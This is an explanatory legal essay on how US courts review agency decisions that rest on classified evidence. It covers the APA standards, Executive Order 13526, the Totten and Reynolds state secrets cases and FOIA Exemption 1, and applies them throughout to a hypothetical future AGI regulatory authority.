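# State Secrets and Classified Records in Judicial Review, from Reynolds to a Future AGI Authority

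## How courts review agency decisions, and what secrecy changes

Federal agencies in the United States grant licences, ban products, impose sanctions and write rules. A person or company harmed by such a decision can usually ask a federal court to review it, under general terms that Congress set in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The judge reads the agency's reasons and the evidence it had, and asks whether the law and the evidence support the decision, rather than deciding the matter afresh. This works only if someone outside the agency can read the file. Part of the file may be classified, meaning that an authorised official has marked it as harmful to national security if disclosed. The challenger normally cannot read that part, and the judge either reads it without the challenger's help or does not read it at all.

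This difficulty would be unusually large for a public authority that built, licensed or controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. No such authority exists, so the "AGI body" is hypothetical. Its evidence would probably include what its most capable systems can do, how to attack them, and what foreign programmes are doing. Officials could try to classify all of this under current rules. No court has decided whether a judge could still test such an authority's reasoning if it refused a company a licence, or ordered a system shut down, and kept most of the evidence secret. The answer has to be inferred from rulings about other bodies, including the military, the intelligence agencies and the departments that impose sanctions.

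### What a reviewing court does

Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a challenger can win. The text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, requires a court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The court must also set aside action that violated a constitutional right, exceeded the agency's statutory powers or skipped a required procedure. The section begins with the court's duty to decide "all relevant questions of law" (LegalFix, *§ 706. Scope of review*). Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Secrecy interferes less with these legal questions, because statutes are public and a judge can often decide whether an agency had a power at all without seeing much of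 the evidence for using it.

Evidence matters most in arbitrary-and-capricious review, the ordinary test of whether an agency considered the right matters and explained its decision rationally. The leading example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety regulator had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then learned that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach, doubted that such belts would save many lives, and scrapped the whole requirement without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary. It explained that an agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to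 pass as expertise. The insurers who brought the case could point out the omission because the regulator had treated airbags as effective in its own earlier findings, which were public.

A related test, substantial evidence, applies by statute to decisions that an agency makes after a formal hearing. Under this test, a court decides whether the record holds enough relevant evidence that a reasonable person could accept the agency's conclusion. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. treated the two tests as the same where the dispute is over factual support, so the choice between them seldom decides a case. Neither is hard for an agency to meet. In *Good Samaritan Hospital v. Mathews* (1979), as quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, the Ninth Circuit explained that section 706 spares judges "the time consuming and difficult task of weighing evidence" and gives proper respect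 to the agency's expertise. Even a judge who had every classified page would therefore decide only whether a reasonable body could have reached the AGI body's view of a dangerous system on that evidence, not whether the view was right.

Courts review an agency's decision on the administrative record, which consists of the documents and evidence the agency had before it when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a motorway through a park in Memphis, the lower courts had relied on sworn statements that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected those as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for review on the full record. Section 706 requires a court to "review the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party", and in most cases the court reviews the cited parts. Records can run to many thousands of pages, and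 the challenger's lawyers and experts search them for contrary studies or unanswered objections for the judge to read. If the record is secret, the challenger cannot see it to cite it, so either the judge searches it herself, probably without technical staff, or nobody outside the government does.

The Chenery rule, which is closely tied to the record, allows a court to uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission based its order on what it considered established judge-made principles of fairness, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order.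 Government lawyers offered other reasons, drawn from the Commission's experience with reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not adopted, and returned the case. The Commission then reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

To apply the rule, someone has to compare the government's defence in court with the original reasons on file. If those reasons are in a classified memorandum, only the judge can make the comparison, and the challenger cannot tell whether the government has changed its story. If the agency drafts a public explanation after the lawsuit begins, that explanation may describe the secret reasons fairly or may improve on them.

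When a challenger wins, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency, a step lawyers call remand. The court may cancel the decision at once or leave it in force while the agency repairs it. On remand the agency can explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, on the programme protecting immigrants who arrived as children. A winning challenger therefore often gets a better explanation but the same outcome, as the managers in *Chenery* did. If that explanation were classified, it would be worth even less to the company that won.

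### Who decides what is secret

Classification in the United States rests almost entirely on presidential orders. Lauren Harper notes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that the most notable exception is nuclear-weapons information, which Congress covered in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The governing order is Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009.

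The order was still in force late in 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, treated it as current in an August 3 notice on automatic declassification (ISOO, 2026). Later that month, ISOO's director named the order as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). No replacement had appeared by early December. The White House had begun an overhaul in 2022, but it had produced no new policies by the end of 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). A president acting alone could still rewrite the order, and that would change the secrecy rules for an AGI body unless Congress had written separate rules into the statute that created it.

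There are three levels, which differ only in the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure. Confidential information would cause "damage" to national security, Secret information "serious damage", and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". ISOO's text of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) attaches four conditions to any first decision to classify:

- An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
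- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods.
- The official expects damage from disclosure and can identify or describe it.

Two of the categories would suit an AGI body well: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". A private laboratory's own test results, however alarming, would not qualify unless the government first had some form of ownership or control over them.

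Few people hold original classification authority. According to ISOO, nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this authority for the 2024 fiscal year, nearly all at the Secret or Top Secret level. Most classified documents are created through derivative classification, in which an employee with a security clearance summarises or reuses material that is already secret and carries the marking forward. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. According to Harper's article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, ISOO stopped reporting the totals because the agencies' data were so poor. A judge may therefore be reviewing a page marked secret by an official who never independently assessed whether disclosing it would cause harm.

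Several rules in the order affect litigation. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. However, the instruction about doubt creates no rights "subject to judicial review". Officials must also mark which portions of a document are classified, which in principle lets an agency separate the public part of a record from the secret part. But they may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something new. An AGI body could use this rule to classify a collection of published research results, though it would have to show what the collection added.

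Waiting for declassification will rarely help a litigant. Officials who cannot set an earlier declassification date normally choose ten years and may choose up to 25. At 25 years, permanently valuable records lose their classification automatically, but ISOO's August notice lists many agencies with approved exemptions, some of which extend past 50 and 75 years. Members of the public can ask for an earlier review and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. In August 2026 that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline, as ISOO's director acknowledged.

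Officials also classify too much, and the government does not dispute this. The Public Interest Declassification Board, the official advisory body on the subject, describes overclassification as chronic and longstanding in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). A presidential order of March 2025 required agencies to examine whether their policies led them to classify more than security requires, and to report to the White House budget office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did so that June (NRC, 2025).

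Nobody has measured how much material is overclassified across the government, but two experienced readers gave their impressions in 2004. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 11, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, put the overclassified share at about half when a House subcommittee pressed her. ISOO's inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked in 2024, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the contents deserved protection. The estimates give a judge good reason to doubt that everything in a classified file needs to be classified, but she can't use them to identify which pages don't.

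### Three routes for a secret document

Courts handle secret documents in three quite different kinds of case, and the rules for one do not fully fit the others. Suppose an AGI body holds a classified report on tests of a company's AI system.

An engineer who was injured during the tests sues the contractor that ran them and asks for the report as evidence. The government can respond with the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it keep evidence out of a civil case when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court gave the privilege its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The judge may read the report privately, which lawyers call in camera review, or may rule based on the government's sworn explanation without reading the report, but the engineer does not see it. If the judge upholds the privilege, neither side can use the report, and the judge cannot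 rely on it in deciding who wins. The engineer can continue with his other evidence, but in some cases the court dismisses the suit because continuing, even without the report, would risk revealing the secret.

A journalist wants the same report for a story. She can request it without having been injured or filing a lawsuit, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any member of the public a right to request agency records. The body refuses under FOIA Exemption 1, which lets agencies withhold properly classified records. If she sues, the judge usually relies on the body's written account of why the report is secret, and may also read the report privately (in camera). If the body wins, she gets a redacted copy or nothing. The court decides only whether she may have the document, not whether the body acted sensibly based on the tests.

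The company, meanwhile, has lost its licence because of the report and is challenging that decision under the APA. This time the government wants the judge to read the report. It belongs to the classified record, the part of an administrative record that is classified and withheld from the challenger. Government lawyers give it to the judge as an ex parte submission, which the other side does not see. The company receives the unclassified part of the record and perhaps an unclassified summary, a description of the secret evidence that is safe to share. In some proceedings a lawyer with a security clearance may read the evidence but may not discuss it with the client. Even if the report stays secret, it remains part of the case, and the judge can rely on it to uphold the loss of the licence.

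Secrecy can therefore deprive the engineer of his evidence, while in the licence case the government keeps its evidence and the company loses only its chance to answer it. A FOIA request would not solve the company's problem, because the company could lose the FOIA case under Exemption 1 and still face the same report in the licence case. If the AGI body instead claimed the state secrets privilege over its own record, it would in principle also give up its own use of the report, and would have to defend its decision on the rest of the record.

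## The origin of the state secrets privilege, 1876 to 1953

Judges created the state secrets privilege, and Congress has never put it into a general statute. The Supreme Court developed it in an 1876 case about a Civil War spy and a 1953 case, *Reynolds*, about an air crash. The 1876 case lets a court dismiss a lawsuit at the start if the subject of the suit is secret. *Reynolds* protects only particular pieces of evidence.

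### The spy's contract

In July 1861, three months into the Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln hired William Lloyd for $200 a month to travel through the Confederate states and report on their troops and fortifications. Lloyd stayed behind Confederate lines until the war ended and sent information to Lincoln. The government repaid his expenses but never paid his salary, which would have come to roughly $9,000. After his death, the administrator of his estate sued for the money in the Court of Claims, which heard financial claims against the federal government. Its judges divided evenly over whether Lincoln could bind the government to such a contract, and they dismissed the claim so that the estate could appeal.

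In *Totten v. United States*, the Supreme Court accepted that the contract was lawful but held that the estate could not sue over it. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a president could employ secret agents in wartime and pay them from a fund under his control. But he reasoned that Lloyd and Lincoln must both have understood that neither would reveal the arrangement, so the estate broke the agreement by suing to enforce it. If agents could sue whenever they felt underpaid, trials would expose their work and the people they had dealt with, and the government could no longer run a secret service. Agents would have to accept whatever the officials in charge of the fund chose to give them.

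Field also stated a broader principle, that public policy forbids any suit whose trial would "inevitably lead to the disclosure" of matters the law treats as confidential. He compared state secrets to what people tell a priest, a spouse, a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison is not exact, because those confidences normally keep only particular testimony out of a trial. A customer can still sue a company even though the company's lawyer may not repeat what it told him. But the claim by Lloyd's estate rested entirely on a contract whose existence was secret.

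Lawyers call this rule the Totten bar. A judge applying it can dismiss a case after reading the complaint, without asking which documents would be dangerous to disclose or how badly the plaintiff needs them. The Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). The plaintiffs, a husband and wife from a hostile country, said that they had spied for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) during the Cold War and that the agency had broken its promises to them. They also relied on the constitutional right to due process, but the Court held that the bar covered those claims too (Bennette Kramer, Federal Bar Council, 2005).

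The Totten bar would be unlikely to block a suit by a company that lost its licence from an AGI body, because both sides would already know about the licence and its loss. But a laboratory employee who secretly gave the body information in return for a promised payment would be in much the same position as Lloyd.

### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports* (1953) lists the dead as six of nine crew members and three of four civilian observers, while Louis Fisher's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2007) gives five of eight crew and four of five civilians.

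Phyllis Brauner, Elizabeth Palya and Patricia Reynolds, the widows of three civilian engineers, sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees. They had to prove negligence, and the Air Force held most of the evidence. Their lawyers asked for the Air Force's official accident report, the statements of the three surviving crew members and written answers to 31 questions.

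Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, reconstructed the exchange from the court files. Government lawyers said that engine trouble had begun "almost immediately before the crash". When asked for details, they said that manifold pressure in one engine had dropped at around 19,000 feet. They denied that the government had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating. They withheld the report, relying on an old statute about how departments keep their papers and on the rules against hearsay. They did not yet claim that the report contained military secrets.

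William Kirkpatrick, a federal trial judge in Philadelphia, ruled in June 1950 that the widows could have the documents. The Air Force then invoked national security. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, signed a formal claim of privilege based partly on the plane's secret mission and equipment. Major General Reginald Harmon, the Air Force's chief lawyer, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors at the government's expense. The survivors could reread their statements first and testify about anything not classified.

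At a hearing that August, Kirkpatrick asked whether a court could review the executive's decision that something was a military secret. A Justice Department lawyer replied that the decision belonged to the executive alone. In September Kirkpatrick ordered the Air Force to show him the papers so that he could check whether they contained anything confidential. Other judges had done the same. In 1949 a federal judge in New York had read a Navy report on a fatal air crash on Long Island, found no military secret in it and ordered the Navy to hand it over. The Air Force refused to show Kirkpatrick its papers, so he treated its negligence as proved and, after a hearing on damages, awarded the widows a total of $225,000.

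The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award in December 1951. It reasoned that Congress had agreed to let injured people sue the government much as they would sue a private party, and had put justice for them ahead of a department's interest in keeping accident reports confidential. The court also reasoned that if an official's word settled the question of privilege, judges would give up part of their job, and officials might soon withhold records merely because they were embarrassing. Under the ruling, the Air Force could still refuse to show its report to anyone, but it would have to pay the widows.

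### The Supreme Court's compromise

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on March 9, 1953, by six votes to three. Government lawyers had argued mainly that department heads could withhold any document if they thought this served the public interest. The widows had argued that Congress gave up any such power in the 1946 Act. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who wrote for the majority, decided neither question. He relied instead on the rules of civil procedure, which allowed a judge to demand only documents that were "not privileged". The law of evidence already recognised a privilege for military secrets, so if the report fell within that privilege, Kirkpatrick could not penalise the Air Force for withholding it.

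Vinson still had to explain how a judge could check a claim of secrecy without exposing the secret. He borrowed a solution from the right against self-incrimination. If a judge made a witness explain fully why an answer would incriminate him, the witness would have to confess, but always taking his word would invite abuse. Courts therefore decide from the question and the surrounding circumstances whether an answer might incriminate the witness. Vinson wanted a similar compromise for military secrets. He wrote that judges could not abandon control over evidence to the "caprice of executive officers", but he would not let them demand to see the document in every case.

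He then applied this approach to the report, which no judge had read. The country was preparing its defences, air power was central to them, and new electronic devices were useful only while they stayed secret. The plane had gone up to test such devices. The majority concluded from these facts that there was a "reasonable danger" that the report would refer to the equipment.

The government had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. Nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash, so the majority thought the widows could probably prove the cause from the survivors' testimony. Because they had not tried, the majority called their need for the report "dubious".

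The widows also cited criminal cases in which prosecutors had to choose between revealing a secret and letting the defendant go free. Vinson answered that those cases rested on the unfairness of prosecuting someone while hiding material that might help his defence. He saw no such unfairness in a civil case where the government was a defendant only because it had agreed to let people sue. An AGI body might instead sue a company, perhaps to collect a penalty. If it withheld documents the company needed for its defence, the company could argue that this part of *Reynolds* did not apply, and the opinion does not settle whether that argument would be right.

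Justices Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson dissented in a single sentence that adopted most of the reasoning in Judge Albert Maris's opinion for the Third Circuit.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to Kirkpatrick's court, where the widows could still win. If the survivors' testimony had proved useless, the widows' lawyers could have asked for the report again with a stronger argument. The lawyers apparently did question the survivors, according to the Justice Department's March 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award, roughly two months after the case came back.

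### The Reynolds procedure

Judges still use the method that Vinson set out, and the Supreme Court upheld claims of privilege in two cases in 2022. It has five parts:

1. The head of the department that controls the information makes a formal claim, after considering the matter personally. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege.
2. The judge asks whether there is a reasonable danger that producing the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret in the interest of national security.
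3. How far the judge probes depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. She should not lightly accept a claim against someone with a strong need. Where the need is weak, the formal claim and the circumstances may be enough.
4. The judge has no automatic right to read the document. If the circumstances already show the danger, she should not insist on seeing it, even alone in her chambers.
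5. Once the judge upholds the claim, the evidence stays out of the case, however much the other side needs it.

Requiring the department head to be personally involved is supposed to prevent routine claims. Vinson took this requirement partly from a 1942 British decision, in which the judges expected the minister to have seen and considered the documents himself. American courts have sometimes relaxed it. In *The State Secrets Privilege*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Jennifer Elsea and Edward Liu (2022) describe a 1979 appeal by the inventor of a cryptographic device who was suing the government over a patent. The director of the National Security Agency had sworn that disclosing certain documents would be a crime, but had never formally claimed the privilege. The court protected the documents anyway because it thought insisting on the formality would achieve little.

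An AGI body would have to work out who could claim the state secrets privilege. A single director would presumably count as a department head. If several commissioners ran the body, a court might have to decide whether the chair could claim the privilege alone or whether every commissioner had to consider the documents.

A litigant's need for evidence affects only how closely the judge examines the government's secrecy claim. If a widow has no surviving witnesses and cannot prove her case without the accident report, the judge should look harder at the claim and may decide to read the report. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. approved a judge's private reading of the evidence because the plaintiffs' suit depended on it. But a judge who finds a real military secret may not weigh the widow's loss against the harm of disclosure.

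Fisher objects mainly to the limit on judges reading documents in private. Without the document, he argues, a judge has only the word of officials who may want to hide their own mistakes, and cannot tell whether they are being capricious. He also denies that showing a document to a judge in private amounts to disclosing it. Vinson wrote that even this could endanger security, but did not explain how Kirkpatrick's reading an accident report would have done so. A few extremely sensitive documents might pose a real risk, which would justify special precautions for them, but that is a weak reason for letting a judge rule on an ordinary accident report without reading it.

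The same inference from circumstances could favour the government in a damages suit against an AGI body. A judge might accept that tests of a powerful AI system had military importance and that a report on them would probably mention how the system worked, much as the Reynolds majority reasoned about the bomber. An injured engineer's best argument for having the judge read the report would then be that no witness or other record could replace it.

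### What the accident report contained

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died at Waycross. In February 2000 she typed "B-29" and "accident" into a search engine and found the website of a man who collected and sold military accident reports. A few weeks later she had the declassified report on her father's flight. She expected to read about secret equipment but found only a few references to it, with no description of what it was or how it worked.

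According to Fisher, the report showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields on the plane and to brief the civilians on using parachutes or escaping in an emergency. He also concluded from it that the government had answered the widows falsely in 1950, when it denied having prescribed any changes to prevent the engines from overheating.

Some details did concern the mission. The report named the unit in charge, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and recorded that its work required aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. It also detailed what the Air Force required to fix engine and mechanical problems.

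Patricia Reynolds, by then Patricia Herring, joined relatives of the other two widows in trying to reopen the case. In 2003 they asked the Supreme Court to correct its judgment, and it refused without giving reasons. They then sued in the federal trial court in Philadelphia to set aside the settlement, arguing that the government had deceived the courts. They sought the $55,000 the widows had given up by settling, which came to more than $1 million with half a century of interest. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2004. The Third Circuit, which had ruled for the widows before the Supreme Court reversed it in 1953, affirmed the dismissal in 2005.

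Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States of America*, explained that courts very rarely reopen a case after a final judgment. The families had to prove an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that had in fact deceived it. His examples of serious enough misconduct were bribing a judge and fabricating evidence. Since the families accused Finletter and Harmon of making false statements under oath, they had to show at least that the two men had committed perjury. They could not do so if the statements could reasonably be read as true.

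The case then depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's statement. He had written that the airplane carried confidential equipment, and had objected to disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" meant the equipment, the families had a strong argument that the claim was misleading, because the report did not explain how the equipment worked. But the report did discuss the workings of the B-29, which the claim covered if "its" meant the airplane. Aldisert found this second meaning more natural, since people speak of an airplane's mission more readily than of a piece of equipment's. The widows' own lawyers had also read it that way in the 1950s, when they quoted the sentence to the Supreme Court and added "the airplane's" in brackets after "its".

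That was enough to defeat the claim of perjury, so the Third Circuit never decided whether the report had contained military secrets. The Supreme Court had quoted Finletter in 1953 as describing a "highly secret mission", but Aldisert's opinion quotes his claim as saying "confidential", and the discrepancy is unexplained. The Supreme Court left the Third Circuit's decision in place in 2006 with its final order in the families' case, which Fisher cites in a later article, *The State Secrets Privilege* (2016).

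### Was the claim misleading?

Fisher thinks Finletter's statement was misleading, whether or not he intended it to be. Newspapers had reported the day after the crash that the plane was carrying secret equipment, so that fact no longer needed protecting. The courts needed to know whether the report contained anything more about the equipment, and the government never clearly said. In its Supreme Court brief, it claimed the privilege "to the extent" that the report revealed military secrets about the plane. In 2004, government lawyers argued that neither Finletter nor Harmon had made any specific statement about the report's contents. Yet the majority in 1953 had upheld the privilege largely because of what the two men swore. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives legal help to journalists, goes further than Fisher and calls the military's sworn statements false.

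There is little evidence for the families' belief that the government had used the case to establish a new privilege. As the Justice Department pointed out in 2006, most of the government's brief in *Reynolds* defended a much broader power to withhold documents, and only a few pages concerned military secrets. Officials who had lied to win that privilege would probably have given it more space. The simpler suspicion, that the Air Force wanted to hide its negligence, is harder to dismiss because the accident report contained clear evidence of negligence.

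The government's strongest argument is that details which look harmless now could have been valuable to the Soviet Union around 1950. The trial judge in 2004 thought an enemy could have used information about the B-29's faults and how the Air Force fixed them, and that officials at the time were better placed to judge the danger than laypeople with hindsight. The Justice Department argued that the report could also have led a spy to Project Banshee, a plan for a pilotless guided missile. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory, because an adversary might piece together a secret from facts that reveal little separately. Aldisert thought it nearly impossible to know, fifty years later, which facts would have interested a Soviet spy.

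The theory is plausible for the squadron's name, the altitude and perhaps the engineering details, but much less convincing for the missing safety briefing. The Justice Department knew of no sign that the tendency of B-29 engines to catch fire was classified when the widows sued, and the Air Force had been willing to let the survivors testify about the cause of the crash if they left out classified facts. It could probably have released much of the report too, with the sensitive lines blacked out. Elsea and Liu note that courts now try to separate secret from harmless material where they can, though some worry that even a redacted document would give an adversary useful pieces of information. Kirkpatrick could have separated the material in 1950 if the Air Force had let him read the report.

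## Judges and classification claims under the Freedom of Information Act, 1966 to 2026

In 1974, Congress gave judges in FOIA lawsuits the right to read what the agency withheld and told them to decide for themselves whether the documents were properly classified, but judges have used both powers sparingly. Congress has never given judges a general right to read the documents behind a state secrets claim.

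FOIA, enacted in 1966, replaced a section of the APA that let agencies keep records secret "in the public interest" and gave requesters no remedy in court. It required agencies to produce requested records unless one of nine exemptions applied. Exemption 1 covered matters that an executive order required officials to keep secret for reasons of national defence or foreign policy. If a requester sued, the judge was to decide de novo (afresh), and the agency had to justify its refusal. As written, this standard is much harder on the government than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

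### The papers on a nuclear test

In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Richard Nixon had received conflicting advice about Cannikin, a nuclear test planned for Amchitka Island in Alaska. Patsy Mink, a member of Congress, asked for the advice, and when officials refused, she and 32 colleagues sued under FOIA. An under secretary of state swore that most of the papers were Top Secret or Secret under the executive order then in force, and the trial judge ruled for the government, relying on his statement. The appeals court told the judge to read the papers and release any harmless parts that he could separate from the secrets. The test took place in November 1971, more than a year before the Supreme Court decided whether the judge could read the papers and release parts of them.

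In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), Justice Byron White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that judges could not review whether records withheld under Exemption 1 had been properly classified. He reasoned that Congress had chosen to follow the president's decisions about secrecy. Once an official swore that the papers were classified under the president's executive order, a judge could not even read them in private to look for harmless passages. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but blamed Congress, which had left citizens no way to question a secrecy stamp "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" the decision behind it. The government conceded that one letter had been Top Secret only because it was going to accompany a Top Secret report, which gave some reason to doubt the classifications.

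White treated unclassified internal advice, which falls under Exemption 5, more flexibly. A judge could read those papers, but the agency should first have a chance to use detailed affidavits (sworn written statements) or testimony to justify withholding them. Courts now follow much the same sequence for classified papers.

### What Congress changed in 1974

Congress rewrote Exemption 1 in 1974, amid the Watergate scandal. Agencies could now withhold information under it only if the information was "in fact properly classified" under the executive order, so officials had to follow the order's procedures and meet its substantive criteria. Judges gained express power to read any withheld record in camera, classified or not. Agencies also had to release whatever they could reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

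The main fight was over how closely judges should examine classification decisions. The original proposal had judges ask only whether a classification had a "reasonable basis", Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*. Senators struck those words, leaving classification claims subject to the same independent review as the other exemptions. President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill and offered to accept the reasonable-basis test instead. He thought the bill unconstitutional, largely because it made the executive prove that classification was more reasonable than release, according to *Executive Privilege and the Freedom of Information Act*, a law-review note. Congress ignored the offer and overrode the veto.

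The committee that reconciled the House and Senate versions wrote in its report that it expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit about a classified record, because those agencies had special insight into the harm that disclosure might do. Congress did not put that sentence into the Act. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin 2020) notes that some commentators think the committee wrote it to placate President Ford. The same report kept the burden of proof on the government and called private reading of the records by judges "necessary and appropriate" in many situations. Judges have nonetheless relied on the "substantial weight" sentence ever since, and Schulhofer concludes that most of them now apply in practice the reasonable-basis test that Congress rejected.

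### A request from start to finish

If Congress made the AGI body subject to FOIA, a journalist could request its report on tests of a company's AI system. Officials would have to find the report, go through it section by section, and send her either a redacted copy or a refusal. She would normally have to appeal within the agency before suing. In court, she probably wouldn't get a trial or a chance to question officials under oath. Judges decide nearly all FOIA cases on written submissions, and they have largely stopped allowing requesters to demand further evidence from the agency.

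Judges rely mainly on the agency's affidavit. They accept it if it describes the reasons for secrecy in specific detail, shows that the information logically falls within the exemption, and meets no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. In many rulings the test is whether the explanation is "logical" or "plausible". A bare statement that a report contains intelligence sources and methods should not be enough. An official might instead explain that the report describes a planned transfer of a prisoner to an unnamed ally, and that disclosure would endanger the prisoner and damage relations with the ally. If the explanation is itself secret, the judge may accept a second affidavit that the requester never sees. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., approved this practice in *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (1979), but added that a judge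 who found the secret affidavit harmless could order its release.

Agencies usually file a Vaughn index with the affidavit, listing each withheld record with a description and the exemption claimed for it. The D.C. Circuit created the index in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) because agencies had been making general claims and leaving judges to search the documents for support, without help from requesters, who did not know what the documents contained. Schulhofer points out that courts can reject an index too vague for the requester to argue against. But Margaret Kwoka, a law professor cited by Perlin, found that many indexes had become boilerplate and that the parties often argued over whether the index was adequate instead of whether the records were exempt.

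The agency must also show that it has released everything it reasonably can. In December 2025 a judge largely upheld the State Department's redactions in records about the 1979 assassination of the American ambassador to Afghanistan, but told the department to clarify whether it had withheld unclassified material under Exemption 1 (Blutstein, in *Court opinion issued Dec. 31, 2025*). Since 2016 the Act has also barred agencies from using an exemption unless they foresee actual harm from disclosure or another law forbids release.

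If doubts remain, the judge may read the documents privately. The D.C. Circuit encouraged this in *Ray v. Turner* (1978), but only when the judge is still uncertain after giving the affidavit substantial weight. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, has called private reading "the exception, not the rule".

Sometimes an agency provides no list of documents. In a Glomar response, it refuses to confirm or deny that it has any records, because the answer would reveal a secret. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a reporter asked for CIA records connected with the ship, the agency argued that their existence was classified, even though newspapers had described the operation at length. If the AGI body gave this answer to the journalist, she would not even learn whether it had tested the system.

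Independent review also has an unexpected disadvantage for requesters. Because the judge is supposed to decide the question afresh, courts let agencies raise exemptions during the lawsuit that they did not mention when they refused the request. The Chenery rule would stop an agency from changing its reasons this way in an ordinary APA case. Public Citizen's *Margaret Kwoka's new article on the Freedom of Information Act* reproduces her argument that courts should apply the rule to FOIA too, since requesters now face shifting reasons without getting truly independent review.

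### How often the government wins

Mart and Ginsburg (2014), in *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion*, made the first statistical study of what leads courts to order release in Exemption 1 cases. Perlin reports that requesters won all or part of what they wanted in 6 of the 163 district court decisions (3.7%) in the study's Washington sample, which ran from 1974 to 2012. In an interview, the University of Chicago Law School's *Tom Ginsburg on “[Dis-]informing the People’s Discretion”*, Ginsburg agreed with a figure of 5 to 6%, which was perhaps higher because it included appeals. The identity of the parties predicted disclosure better than any other factor measured. On the D.C. Circuit, panels with a Republican majority had never ordered disclosure.

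Perlin examined whether courts were more likely to uphold withholding when the agency's affidavit was better. She collected decisions issued after President Obama's classification order of December 2009, including all those she found from courts outside D.C. and a random sample from the D.C. courts. She scored each affidavit from 0 to 3 without looking at the result, and ten students who scored a sample gave the same marks on average. If the agency had also filed a secret affidavit, which she could not read, she scored it as generously as possible. Courts upheld the withholding in 16 of the 21 cases with the worst affidavits (76.2%), 33 of the 44 in the middle (75.0%) and 35 of the 41 with the best (85.4%). Of all 106 cases, courts ruled against the government in only five and put off a decision in 17, for instance by asking the government for more information or sending the matter back.

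She found no statistically significant link between the quality of an affidavit and the outcome, and concluded that most courts rubber-stamp secrecy claims. The government's win rate with the worst affidavits supports her conclusion, because a judge who found an affidavit inadequate could have asked for a better one. The lack of a significant link is weaker evidence, because the groups were so small that the study might not have detected it even if good affidavits raised the government's chances by 20 percentage points.

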